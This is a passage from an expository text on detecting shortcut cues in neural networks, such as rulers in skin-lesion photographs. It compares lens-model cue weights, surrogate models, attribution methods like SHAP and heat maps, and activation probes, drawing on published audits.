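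### A factorial design with 172,800 cases

Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, used a much larger factorial design. They work for the Paris company Malt and studied how one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judges software developers on a large European marketplace for freelancers. They combined the possible values of each attribute into 10,800 profiles and matched each one with 16 project descriptions. The model scored all 172,800 pairs three times on a ten-point scale, which would not be feasible with human recruiters.

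They did leave out some impossible combinations, such as a freelancer with no completed projects but a good rating. In 1937, Brunswik had similarly dropped the unrealistic faces from a set of schematic drawings.

Since the attributes varied almost independently, a regression could easily separate their effects. Too little experience lowered the score by 2.25 points relative to an ideal candidate's, no reputation on the platform lowered it by 1.19, and quite different technical skills lowered it by 0.69. A woman's or an Arabic man's name changed the score by 0.002 points or less, which was not statistically significant. A weighted sum of the attributes accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores.

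The averages don't show some small differences between groups. A lack of experience lowered the scores of candidates with Arabic names by 0.07 points less than those of candidates with European men's names, while a lack of reputation lowered them by 0.07 points more. Hoffmann and colleagues say that the model applies "fundamentally different evaluation criteria" to different groups. This seems too strong, because 0.07 points is only about 3% of the penalty for inexperience, and with so many cases even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. However, the model gave more weight to demographic characteristics when it ranked candidates side by side instead of scoring them one at a time.

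Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that their profiles don't represent the real marketplace, and say they accepted this in order to separate the attributes. This may have affected one result. The model marked candidates down for charging less than the client had offered, and in one case the explanation it generated was that a low rate "may indicate limited experience". That may well be a sensible inference on the real platform, but in the experiment the profile already stated the candidate's experience. The penalty may therefore partly reflect how the model responds to odd profiles, such as an expert who works cheaply, and could be smaller among real freelancers.

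### Correlational and causal weights

The weights from the marketplace study and those from the European Court of Human Rights study look alike, but they answer different questions. Weller and Barkett used real court cases, in which the cues had their natural correlations. Each of their weights describes how a model's decisions differed between cases that differed in one cue and had the same values on the other listed cues. Hoffmann and colleagues changed the cues themselves, so their weights describe what happens to the score when an attribute changes and everything else stays the same. We can call the first kind a correlational weight and the second a causal weight. For the ruler, the causal weight is the average of

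answer to the photograph with a ruler − answer to the same photograph without one

In a factorial design, where the ruler is uncorrelated with the other cues, the two kinds of weight agree. In natural cases they can differ greatly, even with unlimited data. Suppose that a network's answers depend only on how irregular the border is, and that irregularity correlates at 0.95 with the presence of a ruler. The analyst has only a coder's ratings of irregularity, which correlate at 0.9 with the true irregularity. The formula for two standardized cues then gives the border a regression weight of 0.33 and the ruler a weight of 0.67. The ruler gets the larger weight because it correlates more strongly with the true irregularity than the coder's ratings do. More photographs would only make these misleading weights more precise. Pasting a ruler into the photographs would show that it has no effect,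 as long as the pasting itself doesn't disturb the network.

Correlational weights are still useful for predicting a network's answers on more cases from the same archive. The auditor needs causal weights to predict its answers at a clinic where rulers are no longer correlated with suspicious lesions, because causal weights don't depend on how the cues were correlated in the archive.

Causal weights can still vary with the photographs, because a ruler's effect may depend on the lesion beside it, so it is safest to edit photographs from the clinic itself. This requires no biopsies, unlike measuring the ruler's validity there, because the auditor only needs to see how the network's answers change.

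## When the shortcut is not on the list of cues

An auditor can test only the cues they have thought of, whether by pasting a ruler into a photograph or by estimating the ruler's weight in a regression. The experimenters who trained rats to run a maze didn't at first think that the rats might be using the smell of the paint. Judgment analysis also assumes that the judge more or less adds the cues up, which a neural network need not do. If the list leaves out an important cue, or the network combines cues in some other way, the captured weights can be badly misleading.

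### Leaving out the ruler

Suppose a network uses only the ruler, so that its answer equals the value of that cue in standard units. In the archive, the lesion's appearance and the ruler correlate at 0.6. The lesion's appearance has a validity of 0.5 and the ruler 0.6. One analyst lists both cues, and another lists only the lesion's appearance.

| | Both cues listed | Ruler left out |
|---|---|---|
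| Weight on the lesion | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weight on the ruler | 1 | – |
| Environmental predictability (Rₑ) | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| Judge predictability (Rₛ) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Matching (G) | 0.96 | 1 |
| Unmodelled agreement (C) | no remainder | 0.43 |
| Achievement (rₐ) | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The second analyst finds a sizeable weight on the lesion, even though the network ignores it. This weight is the ruler's weight multiplied by the correlation between the two cues. G is perfect, but only because it has to be when there is a single cue with a positive weight on both sides. The low Rₛ and the high C are the signs of trouble. Half of the network's achievement, 0.3 out of 0.6, now comes from the term containing C.

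C doesn't always reveal a shortcut. Suppose the ruler indicated nothing about malignancy beyond what the lesion's appearance already does. Its validity and the network's achievement would then both be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The listed cue would account for all of that achievement (1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3), so C would be zero and the low Rₛ would be the only sign of the shortcut.

Estimating the weights again on photographs from another clinic can show whether the regression left something out. If staff there place rulers haphazardly, the ruler no longer correlates with the lesion, and the second analyst's weight on the lesion would fall from 0.6 to zero. Because the network hasn't changed, the regression must have omitted either a cue or a nonlinearity in the network's rule. This check needs no biopsies. If diagnoses from the new clinic are available, the analyst could also compare C across the two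 sets of photographs. A shortcut's contribution to C should disappear at the new clinic, while the contribution of a genuine sign that nobody had coded, such as scaling, should mostly remain.

### A missing cue or a shared rule

Karelaia and Hogarth write that C may differ from zero because the analyst has left out a cue or because the judge uses the listed cues in a non-linear way. Non-linear use has this effect only if the outcome also depends on the cues in a similar non-linear way. For example, suppose that irregular borders and uneven colour each occur in half of all lesions, independently, and that a lesion is malignant only if it has both. A network that has learned this rule is always right. The best weighted sum of the two cues correlates at 0.82 with both malignancy and the network's answers. The regressions for malignancy and for the network's answers have the same error on every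 lesion, so C is 1, even though no cue is missing and the network has learned the correct rule.

In studies of people, the average C of 0.05 may be too low, because Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero in many experiments that didn't report it. C averaged 0.03 when the experimenter gave people the cue values and 0.13 when people had to work them out themselves. It averaged 0.03 for novices and 0.17 for experts. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that people who had to find the cues were using information the investigators hadn't included. A network that grades photographs also has to find the cues itself, because it receives only pixels.

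The analyst can, at least in principle, separate the two explanations for C by replacing the regressions with averages. For each combination of cue values, the analyst averages the criterion and the answers over all cases with that combination. The residuals then average zero within every combination, so they can't correlate with anything computed from the cues. The cross terms are zero, as in ordinary regression, and the lens model equation still holds. Rₑ and Rₛ now measure how well the listed cues can predict the criterion and the answers using a rule of any shape. In the example of borders and colours, both become 1, so there are no residuals for C to measure.

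With this version, a C above zero can only come from information outside the coded cues. That information might be a ruler, or it might be detail that the coding left out, such as how irregular a border is when the coder recorded only yes or no. The averages are hard to calculate because twenty yes-or-no cues have more than a million combinations, most of which will never turn up in an archive. The analyst therefore has to estimate the averages with a flexible statistical model.

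### What a low Rₛ means for a network

Kaufmann and colleagues point out that people often judge the same cues differently the second time. A person's Rₛ is low if the person is inconsistent, the list of cues is incomplete or the person's rule isn't a weighted sum. According to *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), a paper on using language models to label data, weighted sums fit human judgments quite well, and non-linear parts usually account for little of the variation.

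If a network always gives the same answer to the same photograph, inconsistency can't explain an Rₛ below 1. An Rₛ of 0.6 then means that 64% of the variation in the network's answers comes from cues the analyst hasn't listed or from a rule the regression can't express.

Language models often answer the same case differently on different runs, and repeating the cases shows how much their answers vary. Suppose a model answers every case twice, in separate conversations, and the two sets of answers correlate at 0.81. If Rₛ is 0.6, the listed cues account for 36% of the variation in a single set of answers, and chance accounts for 19%. The remaining 45% is stable from one run to the next, but the regression doesn't explain it.

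This changes the effect of bootstrapping, the replacement of a judge by a regression on the judge's own answers. Bootstrapping removes inconsistency from people's judgments, but with a network whose answers are fixed, it removes either skill or an unlisted shortcut. In the example with the ruler left out, the regression on the network's answers uses only the lesion. It would have an achievement of 0.5 both in the archive and at the clinic with haphazard rulers, whereas the network has 0.6 in the archive and zero at the clinic. An analyst who judged the network by this regression would therefore overestimate its achievement at the clinic.

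### Flexible surrogates

A surrogate is a model trained to imitate another model's answers, and its fidelity is how well it imitates them. The regressions in judgment analysis are simple surrogates. An analyst who suspects that a network doesn't just add up cues can include products of cues in the regression, such as ruler × size, or use a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

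*Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) tried this on DeBERTa, a language model trained to score writing. Random forests given observable features of the texts accounted for 81% to 95% of the variation in DeBERTa's scores on texts left out of the forests' training. Weighted sums with few terms accounted for less. The results do not show whether this was because the scoring rule was curved, because features interacted, or because adding features together had lost information.

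A surrogate that explains 95% of the variation in a network's answers can still omit a serious shortcut. Suppose a ruler appears in one photograph in a hundred and raises the network's answer by two standard deviations. The ruler accounts for 0.01 × 0.99 × 2² ≈ 4% of the variation, so a surrogate without rulers among its cues could still explain 96%.

High fidelity doesn't show that a surrogate has captured what makes the network accurate, either. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear surrogates to networks and found that some with high fidelity predicted the truth less accurately than a linear model trained directly on the data. Researchers who study an open language model as a stand-in for a closed one face a similar problem. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that two models can agree in their predictions while relying on different parts of the input.

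When the analyst knows every input, flexible surrogates can match a model's outputs very closely. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model wrote surrogates for 32 models that predicted patients' outcomes, using only the models' outputs in response to its queries. The fit was worst for neural networks, where the lowest R² was 0.923. But the surrogates were complex, with a median of 128 terms, about 25 of them products of two cues. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that when a judge doesn't combine cues by adding, it may be impossible to say how important any one of them is. A dermatologist would also struggle to learn much from 128 terms.

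A flexible surrogate can also overfit and leave remainders too small to be informative, so the analyst should measure them on cases the surrogate hasn't seen. *Unbiasing the Measurement of Judgment Accuracy* used simulations to show that too simple a surrogate can bias G, whether it omits cues, omits interactions or fits curves of the wrong shape. The paper recommends fitting all the judges together in one hierarchical model, which gave more accurate values of G. The gain may be smaller for a single network that has answered thousands of cases.

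### Testing whether something is missing

Analysts can test for a missing cue even if they can't name it. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) studied four risk scores using a two-sided design much like the lens model. They trained one model to imitate each score and another of the same kind to predict the outcome from the same features. If the score used a missing feature that also predicted the outcome, the two models' errors should correlate, which is nearly the idea behind C.

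One of the scores was COMPAS, a proprietary American score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation between the errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS, while the intervals for the other three scores lay between 0 and 0.03. The correlation for COMPAS is small, but a second result supports the idea that something was missing. More flexible models barely improved the imitation. On a scale from 1 to 10, the typical error was 2.11 for a linear model and 2.02 for a random forest. If the errors had come from a complicated rule based on the known features, the forest should have done much better. It did so for Lending Club's loan scores, where the error fell from 3.27 to 2.48 on a scale from 2 to 36. Adding 3,000 more people to the COMPAS data hardly helped either.

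*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that needs no model of the judge. The test pairs cases whose listed cues are as similar as possible, then swaps the judge's two answers within each pair at random, many times. If the listed cues contain everything useful that the judge knows, the swaps should make no systematic difference to accuracy. If the real answers are closer to the truth than nearly all the swapped versions, the judge is probably using something else. However, the cues seldom match exactly within a pair, so the effect of a small difference in a listed cue can be mistaken for hidden knowledge.

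Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. They found strong evidence that the doctors used information missing from the nine inputs to a standard risk score, even though the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors. Using such information counts as expertise in a doctor, but the same result for a network would be ambiguous, since the extra information could be a subtle sign of disease or a hospital's mark on the scan.

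To find out which, the analyst can start with the largest remainders. In the ruler example, sorting the photographs by how far the network's answer exceeds the surrogate's prediction would put a long run of photographs with rulers at the top. Heat maps of the pixels that influenced an answer may also highlight an object that is not on the list of cues.

### Searching for unlisted cues automatically

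A language model can also propose the cues. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had one read training texts without their labels and suggest superficial patterns that might predict the labels. It wrote each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. They kept the patterns that were associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another. To test whether a trained classifier used a pattern, they had a language model edit the pattern out of the text while preserving the meaning, then measured whether the classifier's probability for the associated label fell.

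Ravuru and Srivastava tried this on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The search found ten patterns, including a large overlap in words between the sentences and a negation in the second. The edits showed that BERT, an older language model, relied on nine of them and its successor RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the pairing of a word like "always" in the first sentence with one like "never" in the second, although this combination multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten. Even high validity was therefore a poor guide to a cue's utilization. Retraining BERT to discount the shortcuts raised its accuracy on HANS, a test in which word overlap is misleading, from 52.4% to 65.0%.

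On two collections of film reviews labelled positive or negative, the edits confirmed none of the 13 patterns common enough to test, which were words that express an opinion. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this result, because such words are what the task is about. It probably doesn't mean that BERT ignores them. An edit that removes one word of praise but preserves the meaning has to replace it with other praise, so the test shows only that BERT doesn't depend on the particular word.

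Such a search can miss shortcuts. In a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, people had marked mentions of eight identity groups, which can mislead a classifier. The search found six of the eight without seeing those marks, but missed "male" and "female". The search can also find only patterns that a line of code can express, which excludes topic and style. In data on how well AI answers follow precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns survived. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that this could mean either that there was no superficial pattern or that their code couldn't describe it.

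Photographs are harder because some cues have no name, such as whatever allowed networks to grade skin images with the lesion blacked out. A faint texture from one hospital's camera would raise C, but an analyst looking through the largest remainders would see nothing unusual. *“World Knowledge” in the Weights* (2026) looks for such cues inside the network. It traces which internal features feed into a class such as "hummingbird" and picks out those that seldom accompany actual hummingbirds. Someone still has to work out what each feature represents.

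Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, looks for the affected cases instead of the cue. The idea is that a network handles the cases that fit a shortcut by one shared rule but has to learn the exceptions one by one, which makes its answers to them fragile. Kumar applied a fixed disturbance to each training image and noted which answers flipped. On Waterbirds, a standard test in which the background is a misleading cue to the kind of bird, using these cases to rebalance the training raised accuracy on the worst-affected group from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using hand-labelled groups. The method doesn't identify the shortcut, but an analyst could look for it by comparing the fragile cases with the rest.

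### When a language model codes the cues

Longer lists of cues are less likely to omit the shortcut, but they take more work to code, so analysts increasingly have a reason to use a language model for the coding. Its mistakes then affect the estimated cue weights. Suppose a cue is present in 5% of cases and the language model codes it correctly 95% of the time, whether or not it is present. In 1,000 cases, the model will correctly mark the cue as present in about 48 and wrongly mark it as present in another 48. Its codes will correlate with the correct ones at only 0.67. If the cue is independent of the others, its standardized weight will shrink to about two-thirds of what correct coding would give, and Rₛ will fall. If the cue overlaps with others, some of its weight will move to them. Coding errors have much the same effect as leaving part of a cue off the list.

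Coding errors may not affect both sides of the lens equally. In Weller and Barkett's court study, the language models apparently decided from profiles that GPT-5.4-mini had coded, so any coding mistake was part of the evidence they saw, whereas the Strasbourg judges had the real cases. Mistakes would then make the estimates of the court's weights less accurate, but not the estimates of the models' weights, and would lower the agreement between the court and the models for reasons unrelated to how either weighs evidence.

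If the judge reads the original text instead, a coder from the same family of models may share its misreadings. Both might take a passage for a complaint about delay when it isn't one, and the regression would then show a strong reliance on delay. Using an unrelated model as the coder makes this less likely. It also helps to have people check a sample of the coding separately for each cue, including enough cases that the coder marked "yes", because overall accuracy can be high even when half of the "yes" marks for a rare cue are wrong.

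## Attribution: which parts of an input moved an answer

Captured weights require a list of cues and someone to code them. Attribution methods need neither because they work directly on the network's input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a text. They score each part of a single input by how much it moved the network's answer. For photographs, analysts usually display the scores as a heat map, which might highlight a ruler even if nobody had thought to list rulers as a cue.

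### Gradients and baselines

The simplest score is the gradient, which is how fast the answer changes when we nudge one input and hold the others fixed. For a weighted sum, the gradient is the regression weight. For a network, it varies from case to case and can mislead when the answer has levelled off.

Suppose we fade a ruler into a photograph, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (fully visible), and the log-odds of malignancy rise steadily from 0 to 6. The probability then rises from 0.5 to 0.998. When the ruler is fully visible, the gradient of the probability with respect to the ruler's visibility is only 0.015, because the probability is already close to 1. The gradient therefore makes the ruler look unimportant even though it determined the answer.

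Integrated gradients avoid this problem by averaging the gradient over the whole change from a baseline to the actual input:

score for input j = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × average gradient for j on the straight line from b to x

Here x is the photograph and b is the baseline, often an all-black picture. The scores for all the inputs add up to the difference between the network's answers to the photograph and to the baseline, and a pixel that matches the baseline always scores zero. If the baseline is the same photograph without the ruler, the ruler therefore scores 0.498, the full rise in probability. With an all-black baseline, the black marks on the ruler score zero, even if they affect the network's answer.

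### Shapley values

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among players who contribute unequally. In attribution, the cues are the players and the network's answer is the winnings. The analyst reveals a case's cues one at a time, fills in the hidden ones with values from other cases, and notes how far the average answer moves as each cue appears. The movement can depend on which cues are already visible, so the analyst averages over every possible order. For k cues, the Shapley value of cue j is

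φⱼ = sum over all S of [|S|! × (k − |S| − 1)! / k!] × [v(S and j) − v(S)]

where S is any set of the other cues, |S| is the number of cues in it, and v(S) is the average answer when only those cues are visible. With two cues, this becomes

φ₁ = ½ × [v(1) − v(none)] + ½ × [v(1 and 2) − v(2)]

With 20 cues, there are more than 500,000 sets of other cues to try for each cue, so SHAP, the usual software, works from a sample of the sets or hides whole blocks of pixels at once.

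### The link to regression weights

If a judge adds up independent cues, the Shapley values follow directly from the weights. While cue j is hidden, it contributes its weight times its mean to the average answer. Once it is visible, it contributes its weight times its actual value. Nothing else changes, so every order gives the same result:

φⱼ = bⱼ × (xⱼ − mean of xⱼ)

Integrated gradients give the same score if the baseline is the average case. The definitions in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) imply that a method must give this score for a weighted sum if its scores add up to the difference from the baseline and it treats each cue separately when the network does.

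The ruler network described earlier had weights of 0.2 on the lesion and 0.9 on the ruler, in standard units. If half the photographs have a ruler, its value is 1 when present and −1 when absent. Two photographs might score as follows:

| Photograph | Lesion's score | Ruler's score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless-looking mole (−1), with a ruler | −0.2 | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| Very suspicious lesion (+2), no ruler | +0.4 | −0.9 | −0.5 |

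The network ranks the harmless-looking mole as more dangerous because of the ruler, as the scores show. An analyst who had the weights and the cue values could calculate the same scores. Conversely, if the scores for many photographs are available, the analyst can recover the ruler's weight by plotting the ruler's scores against its values and measuring the slope.

If the cues overlap, the result depends on how the analyst fills in the hidden ones. Suppose a network uses only the ruler, and in the archive the ruler correlates at 0.6 with a suspicious appearance. In a photograph of a suspicious lesion with a ruler, both cues have a value of 1. If the analyst fills in the ruler from randomly chosen photographs, the lesion scores 0 and the ruler scores 1, which is correct. If the analyst uses only photographs of similar lesions, most of them have rulers, so the average answer rises to 0.6 once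 the lesion is visible. The lesion then scores 0.3 and the ruler 0.7. The lesion gets credit for an answer it did not affect, much as it did in the regression that left out the ruler. Random filling avoids this mistake but produces unnatural combinations of cues that may never have appeared in the network's training data.

### What each method can miss

Captured weights can hide a rare shortcut. In an earlier example, a ruler added 3 to the log-odds but appeared in only 2% of photographs, so its standardized weight was 0.42. In a photograph that has a ruler, the ruler's Shapley value is 3 × (1 − 0.02) = 2.94, which is hard to overlook. If the analyst averages the absolute Shapley values over the whole archive, the result is only 0.12, and the shortcut is again easy to miss.

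Attribution can also reveal effects that cancel out in the captured weight. If a ruler raises the answer for large lesions and lowers it for small ones, its Shapley values will be positive in some photographs and negative in others.

The choice of baseline can hide a shortcut completely. At a clinic where a nurse puts a ruler in every photograph, a baseline drawn from the clinic's own photographs gives the ruler a score of 3 × (1 − 1) = 0. With the archive as the baseline, the score is 2.94 for the same photograph and network. Both scores are correct, because the ruler explains why the network rates so many of the clinic's moles as malignant but not why it rates one mole above another.

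Heat maps are also limited because they score places rather than properties. A ruler has its own place in the photograph, so its pixels' scores can be added up. But an irregular border and uneven colour occupy much of the same skin, so a bright patch there doesn't show which of them mattered. A regression can separate their effects if somebody has coded both. It can also show the effect of a missing ruler, like the −0.9 in the table, which a heat map can't do because there are no ruler pixels to colour.

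### Scores without labels

An analyst could compute gradients and Shapley values for photographs that nobody has diagnosed, because neither uses the diagnoses. The scores describe only utilization, so the analyst has to find out separately whether the ruler is a valid cue in the archive and at the clinic.

A high attribution score for a cue with no validity doesn't prove that the network is making a mistake. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, discuss "suppressor" variables, which are unrelated to the criterion but help a model remove irrelevant variation from a cue that is related to it. For example, a disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model uses age to interpret the reading.

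A ruler could work in the same way. The width of a lesion in a photograph depends on its true width and on the magnification. The spacing of the ruler's marks shows the magnification, which may have nothing to do with malignancy. A network that divided the lesion's width in the photograph by this spacing would be using the ruler as dermatologists do, and the heat map would still highlight the ruler. An auditor could distinguish this from a shortcut by altering the spacing of the marks. The answer should change if the network is measuring the lesion, but not if it responds only to the presence of a ruler.

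Haufe and colleagues want methods to credit a cue only if it is associated with the criterion, because users tend to assume that such an association exists. They seem right about what users assume. But their remedy would mix the two halves of the lens, a cue's relation to the criterion and its relation to the model's answer, which are more useful apart to someone looking for shortcuts.

### Horses and chest X-rays

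*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known success of heat maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a neural network with an older kind of image classifier on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses accurately. The researchers made the heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the answer backwards through the layers and divides it among the inputs. The network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's often highlighted the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag there, which nobody had noticed. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's "horse" answer, and adding one to a picture of a Ferrari changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

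Looking through thousands of heat maps is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also had a computer sort them into clusters of similar maps. For the horse pictures, it found four: one for the horse and rider, one for hurdles and other riding equipment, and two for the source tag, in upright and in wide pictures. The clustering also exposed a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected the maps by eye. The software had padded the edges of pictures to make them square, and the network had come to rely on the padding in aeroplane pictures, which was mostly plain blue sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's answers. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) points out that a person still has to decide whether an unusual cluster reflects a valid or a spurious strategy.

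DeGrave, Janizek and Lee combined heat maps with two other kinds of evidence in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). Following the approach of several recent systems, they trained networks on 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from one American hospital and 408 with it from journal figures and websites. Any difference between the two sources therefore perfectly predicted the diagnosis. The networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their performance on X-rays from Spain.

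The heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image corners, the diaphragm, and the small letters that mark the left or right side of the body. To test whether the letters affected the prediction, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None had as large an effect as the letters on the positive image, and only four did on the negative one.

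Attribution, unlike a regression on the training X-rays, could separate the letters from signs of disease even if both always appeared with the diagnosis, because it measures how the network responds to each part of the image. The swap is the stronger evidence, although it involves only one pair of images. Janizek said in a 2021 account by the University of Washington's Allen School that a system can appear to behave well on a few X-rays and that the problems become clear only over many.

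### Tests with planted shortcuts

The heat maps in both studies pointed to a real shortcut, but neither study shows how often heat maps miss a shortcut or highlight a cue that the network doesn't rely on. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, investigated this by planting shortcuts. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and pictures of dogs, and gave the training images of one class a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of the network's answers to that class. For the normal networks used as a comparison, the figure was below 10%.

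They then compared the heat maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. On hand X-rays with a tag, four attribution methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for the network that relied on the tag, but also between 0.46 and 0.61 for the normal network. On the dog pictures, plain gradients matched the ideal map slightly better for the normal network (0.76) than for the one that used the tag (0.71). All four methods did poorly on the blur, which has no distinct shape to highlight.

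Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. For a network that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with heat maps, whether or not the experimenters had warned people about possible shortcuts. The heat maps seem to have made people more doubtful, but not doubtful enough to reject the network. The median fell to 2 only for people who had been warned and saw scores for named concepts instead of a heat map.

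The paper also found that, on images without the tag, heat maps from normal and tag-reliant networks were only weakly similar for three of the four methods, so the shortcut may have left some trace. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues from similar comparisons that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, but an auditor with a single network has no normal copy to compare it with.

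A newer experiment casts doubt on the horse example. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs after adding a translucent watermark to some of the 9,600 pictures. The watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one version, half of each in another, and none in a third. The network trained on the first version used the watermark, since its AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer distinguished cats from dogs.

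The heat maps barely reflected this. All five attribution methods typically gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, whichever version the network had learned from. Whether the watermark had been informative or balanced in training explained only 2–3% of the variation in its importance, while its presence in the test picture explained 45–67%. The maps looked much like the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't involve the network. When Clark and colleagues reversed the colour coding, so that dark pixels had the high numbers, some methods gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it.

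The watermark scored highest for networks trained without watermarks. Some of that score may reflect a real effect, because adding watermarks to half the test pictures lowered these networks' AUC from 0.90 to 0.87. The heat maps failed more clearly for the network trained on balanced watermarks. Its AUC hardly changed, from 0.892 to 0.886, but its heat maps highlighted the watermark almost as strongly as those of the network that relied on it.

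None of this undermines Lapuschkin and colleagues' discovery, because they confirmed it by removing and adding the tag. But a bright ruler on a heat map is weak evidence on its own, since rulers have many sharp edges. One control is to scramble the network's last layers and compute the map again, as *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) does with X-rays. If the ruler is still bright, the map may depend more on the photograph than on the network.

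### What the theorems rule out

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that attribution can fail even when the software computes it perfectly. Their main theorem covers methods with the two properties described earlier, including SHAP and integrated gradients. If a network is flexible enough to fit ordinary data, someone using only these scores isn't guaranteed to do better than random guessing when predicting how a slight change to an input would change the answer.

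A network with one cue, the lesion's width, shows why. Since the scores must add up to the difference from the baseline, the width's score is the answer for this lesion minus the average answer. That score doesn't show whether a slightly wider lesion would raise or lower the answer. Two networks can give the same answer for this lesion and have the same average, even though a millimetre more width would raise one network's answer and lower the other's. Even when the network is a weighted sum, the width of an exactly average lesion scores zero, however large its weight.

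The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on eight standard datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance in almost all the tests. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance. The image tests are less relevant to rulers, because they involved changing one pixel at a time and a ruler covers thousands of pixels.

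Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the network many times. They calculate that, if a network's answers can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 queries could show whether it responds to a small change in any of ten watermark pixels. This test would raise no false alarms and would detect over 90% of real effects. An auditor who only wants to know how a whole ruler affects the network's answers needs far fewer queries, and can have the network grade each photograph with and without the ruler.

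*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when cues overlap, a full ranking of them can't be both faithful to each trained model and stable across equally good models. This is less troubling for an audit of one network, because if one copy relies on the lesion and another on the ruler, their rankings should differ.

### Attribution in language models

A language model's inputs are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An analyst can compute gradients for them. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes another method, which is to mask a token and measure how much the probability of the response changes. Masking requires only the model's outputs, whereas computing gradients requires access to its internals.

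Text has no obvious counterpart to an all-black picture. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that a gradient doesn't predict the effect of changing a whole word, and that masking can produce text unlike anything the model saw in training. Masking is more reliable if the model was trained on masked text.

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021), an early test with planted shortcuts, found that the choice of attribution method matters a great deal. The researchers trained text classifiers on data in which certain words gave away the label. Some of the most popular method settings did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had judged too simplistic worked remarkably well for BERT.

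Attribution methods also show weaknesses in tests on newer models. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) reports that, on Llama-3.1-8B, existing methods did much worse on film reviews, where the sentiment is spread over many words. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports that gradient-based scores failed to pick out the relevant words when the text contained distractors. Each paper introduces a method that does best in its own comparison, so the reported gap between new and existing methods may be somewhat exaggerated.

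Using two attribution methods is not much of a safeguard, because their results can differ widely. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026) examines a classifier that detects dementia from transcripts of people describing a picture. Integrated gradients and SHAP both highlighted traces of the transcription process, which may well be a shortcut. But their scores correlated at only 0.36, and for 9 of the 20 tokens that integrated gradients ranked highest, the two methods did not agree on whether the token pointed towards or away from dementia.

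Even when attribution methods agree closely with one another, they may be wrong about what moved an answer. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored a language model's internal features instead of the input words, then switched the features off or strengthened them to measure their effects. Different attribution methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80 but agreed poorly with the measured effects. In pairs of texts that differed only in a sentiment cue, the scores located an inserted cue fairly well, with an AUC of 0.79. When the cue had been deleted, the AUC was 0.52, about the same as guessing. An auditor who suspects that a language model reacts to a missing phrase would do better to put the phrase back and compare the answers.

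## What a network represents and what its answers use

A network computes many intermediate values, known as activations, as it turns a photograph into an answer. Researchers can record them and check whether they contain information about a ruler, a diagnosis or any other labelled property. Hammond couldn't do this with his clinicians and had to infer everything from their answers. But activations can contain information that has no effect on the answer, so finding information about the ruler in them doesn't show that the network relies on it.

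### What a probe can show

The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from the activations. Suppose an auditor has 2,000 photographs, half of them with a ruler. The auditor runs the network on each one, records the activations at one layer, and fits

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₀ + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

where p is the probability that the photograph contains a ruler and the h's are the activations. A layer often has thousands of activations, and a regression with more predictors than cases can usually fit any labels at all, so the auditor has to test the probe on photographs left out of the fitting.

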